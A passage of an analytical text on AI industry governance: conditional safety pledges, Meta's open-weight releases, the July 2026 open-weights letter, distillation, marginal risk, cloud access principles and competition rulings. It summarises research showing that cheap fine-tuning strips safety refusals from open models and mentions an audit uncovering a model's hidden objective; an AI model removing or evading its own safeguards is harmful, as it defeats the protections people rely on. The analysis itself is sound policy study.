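The third situation may well be the most common, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require strong evidence about rivals, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is uncertain.

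Other companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards depending on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser, saying only that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's version is the easiest to check, because the company specified a visible trigger and promised an announcement. But OpenAI would judge its rivals itself, as it would under the assist clause in its Charter.

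The case for such clauses is that they take account of the pressure companies are under. A company that promises to stop no matter what may break the promise when stopping becomes expensive, and governments that relied on it will have lost time. If the company does stop, it may lose customers, researchers and influence while the danger remains. A conditional promise can also help companies coordinate. If every developer promises to be careful as long as the others are, and each can check the others, none has to fear being the only one to slow down.

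But the same condition can make every promise depend on the least careful company. One developer skimps on safety, a second cites the first to justify doing the same, and a third cites both. Each can truthfully argue that its decision adds little to the danger, even if their decisions together add a lot.

The weight this objection deserves depends on the danger. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if its safeguards are weak and a 1% chance if they are strong, and that one of five developers has weak safeguards. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14% when the other four keep their strong safeguards, and 41% when all four relax them. Each company that relaxes its safeguards adds between six and eight percentage points.

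Suppose that one of five developers is careless and the only danger is a terrorist who will use whichever model helps most. He will choose the careless developer's model, so the other four prevent little harm by staying strict. A clause that lets developers relax their safeguards when a rival is careless is therefore easier to justify for misuse than for loss of control, because each company's system could escape control separately. Yet Anthropic's conditions about rivals apply to models that can automate AI research, where loss of control is one of the main fears.

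Anthropic answers that a company that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence its rivals. Other companies did follow its framework, and some copied its biological classifiers, but at the time Anthropic was setting an example by promising to stop.

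## Releasing model weights: Meta's Llama and the industry statement of July 2026

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model or what they pay. For several years, Meta gave up more of this control than any other large American developer. It shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights about a week later. Starting with Llama 2 that July, Meta let almost anyone download the weights.

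### Zuckerberg's case for open release

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the policy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), which he published alongside Llama 3.1. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed versions of Unix. He argued that businesses would want an open model because they could train it on their own data without sending it to anyone, and because no supplier could later change the terms. He put the cost of running the largest Llama at about half that of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

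He also thought open models would be safer. More people would examine them, and if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to keep small groups of criminals in check.

Zuckerberg spoke openly about how Meta would benefit. Selling access to models was not its business, so giving them away cost it little revenue. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want another company to restrict Meta's AI in the same way. If outside developers adopted Llama, they would also improve tools that Meta itself used.

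Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to get Meta's permission to use it, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Only a handful of firms were that big, including rivals such as Google and Apple. Because Meta counted users at the release date, a start-up that later grew past the limit kept its rights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had already rejected Meta's use of the term for Llama 2, partly because of this limit.

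### From Llama to Muse

In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them became irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, linked this change of tone to Zuckerberg's concerns about superintelligence. By then Llama had fallen behind its competitors, and Meta was spending billions of dollars on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

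The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised on the day of the release that the Muse family would include open models.

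On 10 August Meta published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) put it. Meta released that version nine weeks later as Muse Spark Open.

| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Weights free to download, except for the very largest companies |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
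| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed; Meta's most capable series |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Weights under Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms" |

Meta released the weights of its large model three days after it had a better closed model to sell. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says only that the licence lets "many developers" use the model for free. Chen (2026) summarises the release accurately in the title *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

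Releasing Llama was self-restraint if the term means giving up something a company could lawfully keep. Meta gave up control of the model, but it lost few sales because it earned its money from advertising. It became more protective once it had models it could charge for, as one would expect of a business strategy. In the analyst's note *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) interprets the August releases as a way to spread Meta's AI on hardware the company does not control, which is much the same motive Zuckerberg gave in 2024.

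Safety explains the changes less well. If Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish in April, it is odd that Meta could publish a later version in October. Meta says Muse Spark Open had extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. That may be true, but Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, so outsiders could not check the evidence until the release was irreversible.

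Zuckerberg has also promised some outside control. Axios reported that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. Such a board would be most useful for open-weight releases, but Meta did not mention it in its announcement of Muse Spark Open.

This pattern suggests that Meta opens a model when doing so helps Meta, and people who build on its models should plan for times when it doesn't. Developers who built on Llama 4 in April 2025 waited sixteen months for Muse Glimmer. The pattern doesn't prove that Zuckerberg's belief in openness is insincere, and he did deliver the open models he promised in April and August.

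### The letter of 24 July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the best-known open models were Chinese. In July the Beijing developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

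The industry statement of July 2026 argues that the United States will lead in AI by spreading it through factories, hospitals and small businesses, and that a single best model would not achieve this. It says open weights help because firms can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier-model prices for simple tasks. It adds that open weights create competition in cloud services, chips and applications as well as among model developers, and let customers keep control of their data.

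The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks". Developers cannot control weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories reject a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

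The signatories are right that closed models are not automatically safe. But they go on to suggest that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, and they support this mainly with an analogy to open-source software. Volunteers who find a flaw in a program can usually read the faulty lines and write a patch. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way, and releasing a corrected version does not fix the copies that criminals already have.

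The letter's signatories ask the government for computing power for start-ups and researchers, for shared datasets and testing tools, and for no "premature restrictions" on open models. None of them promises to publish anything, so a company could sign the letter and still close all its models.

### Distillation

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the signatories also defend distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The student picks up skills that the teacher's developer had to find by costly trial and error.

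It can be very cheap. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and pays $15 per million tokens. The two billion tokens would cost $30,000, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model from scratch. Training the student costs extra, and a serious effort would use many more answers.

Nobody objects when a company distils its own model, as Meta did when it distilled its larger Muse into the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer (Hugging Face, 2026). The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale, and the White House accused Moonshot of theft on the weekend the letter appeared. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese news service Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports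 that a Moonshot executive denied that Kimi K3 was a copy and credited its progress to new architecture.

Nvidia and the other signatories want policymakers to separate legitimate distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", but they do not explain where the line falls. The companies disagree about whether it is unlawful to break a supplier's terms of service, or only to use fake accounts and stolen passwords. Leaving this question open probably made it easier for so many of them to sign.

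Distillation matters for concentration because it shortens how long a closed developer can stay ahead. If regulators suppressed it entirely, the leading companies would keep their advantage for longer. Without any restraint, though, a company that spent billions on a new model would soon face cheap imitations, and might have less reason to build the next one or more reason to keep it secret.

### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

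The list grew from 25 names at launch to 32 by the next day, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among them. Google joined over the weekend and the total reached about 50. PPC Land reported 77 names a few days later. By 3 August, the updated list on Microsoft's web page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270, including Amazon and SpaceX.

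Most of the first 25 signatories had a clear commercial reason to sign. Shepard (2026) points out that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so wider use means more sales. Nvidia had also announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on its own open-weight models. 吕 adds that Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, can profit from open models on its cloud and avoid depending on one closed supplier, while free models from Meta reduce what closed developers can charge. Investment firms such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that could not afford to train a large model themselves.

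James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, though Meta's best model was closed at the time. None of the leading closed developers had signed at launch, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that they would gain most from a crackdown on open models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and cheap open models threatened the prices that supported their valuations.

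OpenAI and Google then signed anyway. Their signatures matter somewhat, because lobbying for a ban would now embarrass either company. But signing required little of them, since both publish the weights of some models while keeping the strongest closed. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said people had downloaded its open Gemma models more than 300 million times, according to Webull.

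Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the statement. Amazon had signed it, and State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) identifies Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated one. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or the Chinese army.

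Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

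These measures would also suit Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and limits on distillation would slow its cheapest competitors, and even a neutral test would probably block open releases more often, since their developers can't add filters or monitor use. The difference in risk is real, so this doesn't make the test unfair, but it does make "test everyone equally" a less neutral policy than it sounds. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's position, warned that restricted access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors.

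### Do open weights spread power?

The best evidence that open weights protect users from losing access to a model is the experience of Anthropic's customers in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), a dispute between Anthropic and the White House over a security flaw led to export controls that took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A business running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have lost its model.

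Releasing a model's weights also creates price competition, because different companies can host the same model. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through their own services on the day of its release. A customer who dislikes one host's price can move to another and keep the same model, which is impossible with a model that only its developer sells. People who never use an open model may also benefit, because its existence limits what closed developers can charge.

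Open weights also let researchers trace what happens inside the network, repeat an experiment years later and test the model without the developer's permission. However, in the auditing experiment described earlier, the teams that found a model's hidden objective had access to its training data, and most developers who publish weights do not release their training data.

The best-known criticism comes from Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They divide AI into components, including models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and find that opening the model leaves most of the others under the same companies' control. Outsiders can reuse and adapt an open model, but they still need a large company's chips or cloud to run it at scale, and access to that company's customers to sell it. Large companies also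 benefit when volunteers improve software that fits their products, and they invoke openness to argue against regulation, roughly as the signatories did in July 2026.

Muse Spark Open is evidence for much of this. Meta lists four places to download the weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft own three of them. Those companies also own much of the world's AI computing power, and they can earn money from the model no matter who trained it.

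The model's hardware requirements support the same conclusion. The model has 816 billion parameters, so storing it at one byte per parameter takes 816 gigabytes. Two of Apple's largest desktop computers have enough memory between them (1,024 gigabytes), and Meta advertises this set-up. The model uses only 42 billion parameters, or 42 gigabytes, for each token, so a computer that reads 1,200 gigabytes a second can generate at most 28 tokens a second. This is fast enough for one person to read along, but a company with a million customers would need a data centre.

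Open weights let people use and adapt an existing model without anyone's permission, but the power to serve millions of users and train the next model stays with those who already had it. Shared cloud access, covered in "Sharing platforms: Microsoft's access principles and common agent standards", gives users less independence than open weights do. Publishing weights is still worthwhile, but companies exaggerate when they present it as a cure for the concentration of power.

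Users' independence also depends on how good the open models are. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For most businesses, a three-month-old frontier model is a good substitute. The comparison leaves out models that closed developers have built but not released, so open models are further behind what OpenAI or Anthropic can use internally.

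### Removable safeguards and marginal risk

Releasing model weights protects customers from their supplier, but it also lets criminals remove the developer's safeguards. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports training away the refusals Meta had built into its Llama 2 models for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the largest model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in the tests.

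Whether this matters depends on what the criminal could have done anyway. Researchers use the term *marginal risk* for the danger a release adds beyond that of the tools people already have. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing it by naming the threat, examining the risk and defences that exist without open models, looking for evidence of added risk, asking how easily society could defend against it, and stating the assumptions. They found that most of the studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps and so could not show whether open models increased the risk.

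The estimate of how much risk a new model adds depends largely on what it is compared with. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with search engines and textbooks, 5% with the AI models already available, and 6% with a new open model. The new model raises the success rate by four percentage points compared with search engines and textbooks, but by only one compared with existing models. Zuckerberg used search engines as his baseline in 2024. Two years later, a company could compare its model with Kimi K3, which was already on thousands of hard drives, and truthfully report that it added almost no risk.

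Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, since blocking a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it has a serious flaw as a rule for the whole industry, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. Five releases that each add one percentage point would raise the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10%, even though none of the five companies looked reckless. The same problem arises with safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival has done so. A fixed ceiling on total risk would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to set the ceiling and stop any release that would exceed it.

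Closed developers' safeguards therefore mostly delay misuse, and the delay helps more against some dangers than others. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Defenders can do a lot in half a year if they get the strongest closed models first and use them to find and patch flaws. In biology, half a year is little help if Amodei is right that a defence takes years.

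This also weakens the signatories' claim that defenders need open models to keep up with attackers. Defenders who can pay for closed models already have better models. Open models do help defenders who can't pay, who aren't allowed to send sensitive data to an outside service, or whose legitimate security work triggers a closed model's filters, but this group is smaller than the signatories suggest.

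### Openness and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the near term, because more people would get to use the technology sooner. But he worried about the period when developers approach AI far beyond human ability. If the leading developer shares its work then, its rivals catch up, and it loses the lead that would have given it time to deal with a safety problem.

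Bostrom also thought that openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and he regarded openness about safety methods much more favourably than openness about capabilities. His analysis therefore doesn't settle whether openness near the frontier is good. The answer depends on whether one fears a reckless race more than a takeover by the leader.

He was writing about science, code and methods in general, before companies published the weights of large language models. Publishing weights reveals less than publishing the full recipe would, because a rival that downloads Muse Spark Open can run it, adapt it and distil from it, but doesn't learn how Meta would build a better model. The companies that publish their strongest weights are also now more often followers than leaders. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, for example, it revealed nothing about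 OpenAI's methods.

A follower can still tighten the race. With open models three months behind, a closed developer that pauses for four months will probably find that anyone can download a model as good as its best product. Its customers may leave, and the pause will have protected nobody from the capability that worried the developer. Closed developers can negotiate a pause with each other, as "Anthropic's plan to slow the frontier" discusses, but they cannot negotiate with everyone who has a copy of published weights. Bostrom's worry looks more justified now than it did in 2017, when the leading laboratories were publishing freely and nobody was close to needing a pause.

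### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that releases open weights has to build in any restraint beforehand, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

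The removal doubled the share of tasks that Moonshot's model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 81%, compared with only 33% for its predecessor. That is a rise of 48 points, more than four-fifths of the 57.5-point rise it would have had without the removal. Despite Moonshot's efforts, somebody who wanted to break into a company's network was far better off in November than before.

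The likely reason is that hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix an obscure bug can often work out how to exploit it, and Moonshot would not have released a model that was bad at fixing bugs. Filtering should work better for knowledge that is rare and easy to separate, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biological threats before training a small model, and the model still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such material. This protection is much harder to undo than a refusal that somebody can remove for $200, but the model could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt.

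Anyone with enough hardware can download Moonshot's model and check whether it scores about 81%, as reported. The reported 90.5% is harder to confirm because it depends on a version trained with the missing material. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much performance Moonshot gave up by leaving that material out.

Removing dangerous material doesn't seem to have hurt the model's standing. A month after Moonshot published the weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models in the ranking that Raschka used. So other open developers can hardly argue that doing the same would make their models uncompetitive. But they can still decline to do it, and an attacker needs only one comparable model whose developer left the material in.

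## Sharing platforms: Microsoft's access principles and common agent standards

Most companies that promise to share AI let outsiders rent their computers, send requests to their models or use the technical rules by which programs connect to each other, but do not publish their models' weights. Outsiders can build whole businesses on this access, but the platform's owner can usually raise the price, change the terms or end the arrangement.

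### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft (2024) announced its AI Access Principles at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona on 26 February 2024. Its president, Brad Smith, recalled the "Windows Principles" it had published in 2006, after more than 15 years of disputes over its dominance of PC operating systems. Microsoft moved sooner this time, although in January the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. Reuters' *Microsoft announces principles to foster innovation, competition in AI* (2024) said the announcement "could stave off worries about its dominance".

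Four of the eleven principles concern security, responsible AI, training for workers and the environment, and one supports a common interface for mobile networks. The other six matter most to a developer that competes with Microsoft and uses Azure, its cloud service:

| What Microsoft offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Computing power for training and running other developers' models, open or closed | How much, at what price, and who waits when chips run short |
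| AI models and development tools for software makers worldwide | Which models it hosts |
| Public APIs for the models on Azure, which programs on other clouds can also use | The price and terms of use |
| Freedom to sell AI software to Azure customers directly, without a fee | How heavily Microsoft promotes its own products |
| No use of a developer's non-public data to compete with its models | Who checks |
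| Easy export of data to another cloud | The charge, except where a law limits it |

Microsoft expects to revise these principles over time, and it applies them subject to standards for obeying the law and protecting the public. It needs some exception of this kind, because a cloud company should be able to refuse a customer who is designing a weapon. But Microsoft interprets the exception itself and offers rejected developers no appeal.

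The first promise is the hardest to rely on. In July 2024, five months after the announcement, Microsoft told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity". When there are too few chips for everyone, a start-up can't tell from a promise to support all developers whether it will get any. Microsoft could have made the promise testable by reserving a fixed share of new capacity for developers in which it holds no stake and publishing waiting times.

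The promise about exporting data is firmer, and Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Vows Fair AI Practices Amid Antitrust Scrutiny* (2024) singled it out as one that could affect Microsoft's own business. But a customer who leaves has to move more than data. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority announced strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*, a British inquiry in 2025 indicated that Microsoft's licences may also make its other software more expensive to use on competing clouds. The AI Access Principles do not cover those licences.

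### What the FTC found in the partnerships

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) covers three partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Each cloud company also supplied and competed with the developer it had invested in.

The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. Under a September 2023 contract, for example, Anthropic had to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. If Amazon invests $4 billion, gets all of it back as cloud revenue and spends $2.4 billion providing the service, it has acquired a $4 billion stake for $2.4 billion. The discount disappears if Amazon could have sold the same computing power to someone else at full price, but the deal still secures a large customer for years.

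Some contracts also effectively barred at least one developer from launching a model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, or from selling a substantially better version directly. The cloud companies received technical and financial information as well. One of them called this a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", according to the FTC's summary of the report. Another document describes a partnership as a way to learn the "art" of refining models sooner than the company could by waiting for its own models to mature.

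Microsoft's principle on non-public data doesn't forbid a developer from agreeing to share that data. It therefore gives the least protection to a developer that needs money and chips badly enough to sign the information away.

The staff also found signs that smaller developers were having trouble getting computing power. In internal documents, one cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. A cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computing power in bursts and could not commit to long contracts.

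The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They had collected documents only from the five partners, so they could not measure the harm to anyone else. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the report but objected to its section on possible consequences, which he called speculation. He advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection to the predictions is reasonable, but it doesn't weaken the account of the contracts, which the staff had read.

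Later that year Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's purchases of computing power, which left OpenAI freer to use other clouds. In the same agreement, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

### How a shared agent protocol works

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a company's database. Without a common standard, programmers must write a separate connector to link each AI application to each tool. Ten applications and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. If they all follow the same protocol, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, or 110 in total.

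Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an hour for a meeting:

1. The calendar company runs a program, called an MCP server, that accepts requests in the agreed format.
2. The assistant's software connects to the server and asks what it offers. The server returns a list of functions, such as "find free times", and the information that each one needs.
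3. The software passes the list to the AI model, which selects a function and fills in the dates.
4. The software sends the request, often after asking the user for permission, and the server returns the free times.
5. The model writes its answer or selects another function.

The protocol specifies the format of these messages. It doesn't require the calendar company to accept the assistant's requests, or the assistant's maker to allow any particular calendar.

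On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) also started with two other projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a specification that gives coding agents consistent knowledge about a project, according to SiliconANGLE's *Linux Foundation announces Agentic AI Foundation joined by Anthropic, OpenAI, Block* (2025). The payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent.

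Companies fund and oversee the Agentic AI Foundation. Its platinum members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. The foundation has since added 97 members and named David Nalley of Amazon Web Services as chair of its governing board. Anthropic said in *Donating the Model Context Protocol* that the protocol's governance would not change, so its existing maintainers continued to run it. This arrangement makes it harder for one company to shape the standard in its own favour, but it does not give the public a say in decisions.

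Anthropic's donation is still a firmer commitment than Microsoft's principles, which Microsoft can rewrite alone. Anthropic can't take the protocol back from the foundation, and anyone who dislikes its direction may copy it and develop a separate version. Anthropic also gave up a possible way to lock in customers, because a company that connects its tools through MCP can use them with a competitor's model.

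But the donation cost Anthropic little. It earns its money from Claude, and each new tool that supports the protocol makes Claude more useful.

### What the owner keeps at each layer

| Layer | What outsiders gain | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that they can buy or rent to run their own models | Supply, price and often the software needed to program the chips |
| Cloud | The use of a data centre without having to build one | The price, the order in which customers get capacity, and the power to close an account |
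| Model access | A frontier model's answers inside their own products | The weights, the terms of use, and the power to change or withdraw the model |
| Protocol | The right to use, copy and alter the standard | Its own models and products, and the choice of whom to connect to them |

The companies share the most at the protocol layer, where they give up the least by sharing. Chips are expensive and scarce, and the FTC found that switching to different chips can require rewriting software. Nvidia's CUDA programming platform worked only with Nvidia's chips, and in January 2025 customers could use Amazon's and Google's own chips only through those companies' clouds. A start-up could therefore be free to use MCP and still depend on one company for its chips and another for its model.

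### Cutting off a competitor

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, the maker of a programming tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. After OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought Windsurf in July and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

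Later that summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. According to Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025), Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

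OpenAI also forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Such terms are a reasonable defence against distillation, especially as a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards. But a ban on competing *products* reaches much further. Anthropic sells a coding tool, so a software company that builds one on Claude competes with its supplier, even if the software company entered the market first. Anthropic may never enforce the ban against such a customer, but the customer has to plan for the possibility that it will.

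Suppliers are normally free to choose their customers, and few people would expect Anthropic to help OpenAI build a better coding model. But a developer that can refuse to supply competitors has not shared much control over AI. It could make a stronger promise by agreeing to give customers several months' notice before cutting them off for reasons unrelated to safety, and to let an outside arbitrator decide whether a claimed safety reason is genuine.

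### Mythos and the safety case for restricting access

Some restrictions have a strong safety reason. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic explained that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

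Restricting Mythos in this way gives defenders time to fix flaws before open models catch up, and it gives legitimate researchers a version that doesn't refuse their ordinary work. Neither publishing the weights nor selling Mythos to everyone would do both.

The drawback is that Anthropic decides who counts as a defender. An independent researcher who finds flaws in her spare time may struggle to make as convincing an application as a large bank with a security department. Approved organisations also gain an advantage over competitors that are limited to Fable. Approval doesn't guarantee uninterrupted access, as the export controls of summer 2026 showed.

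One way to judge such restrictions is to ask whether they depend on what a customer might do with the model or on whether the customer competes with the supplier. Anthropic restricts Mythos mainly because of what customers might do with it, and gives up some sales as a result. It restricted Windsurf's access mainly over competition. The two reasons can overlap, as when a competitor wants to copy a dangerous model, so a company that cites safety should publish its criteria and let an outsider review its refusals.

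### What competition authorities did next

European officials considered investigating the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI but dropped the idea, according to Tech.co's *FTC Launches Huge Scrutiny of Microsoft’s Many Businesses*. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The authorities have since concentrated on the power of the cloud companies themselves.

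In the United States, FTC chairman Ferguson continued an investigation of Microsoft that his predecessor had opened. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the agency had sent demands for information to at least half a dozen competitors, asking whether Microsoft makes its software harder to use on other clouds and how it bundles AI into Windows and Office. In an earlier demand to Microsoft, the FTC had shown concern that the company cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor. The FTC had not reached a decision when the report was published in February.

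The CMA tried voluntary measures first. In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft announced changes to make it easier for British customers to choose between clouds, and the CMA decided not to investigate their cloud services under its new powers. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and expected it to prompt questions about whether the CMA was using those powers enough. By October the CMA had concluded that further action could be taken to improve customers' choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It also proposed to designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status" in business software, which would let it impose rules on the company's conduct.

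The European Union went furthest when the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026. They were the first cloud services to fall under that law. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reported that the companies have six months to comply. AI was part of the reason for the designation. In June, the Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) had stated that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud.

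The Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper to use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them, and requires it to let users move their data elsewhere. Microsoft had promised much the same in 2024, in principles that it could revise alone. Its designation as a gatekeeper is not a finding of wrongdoing, but from June 2027 it will owe these duties to its European customers by law, with fines of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. Neither duty requires Microsoft to give start-ups scarce chips. The Commission is still investigating whether the law's existing duties are effective for cloud services.

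## Anthropic's plan to slow the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing and said it did not mean halting training or research.

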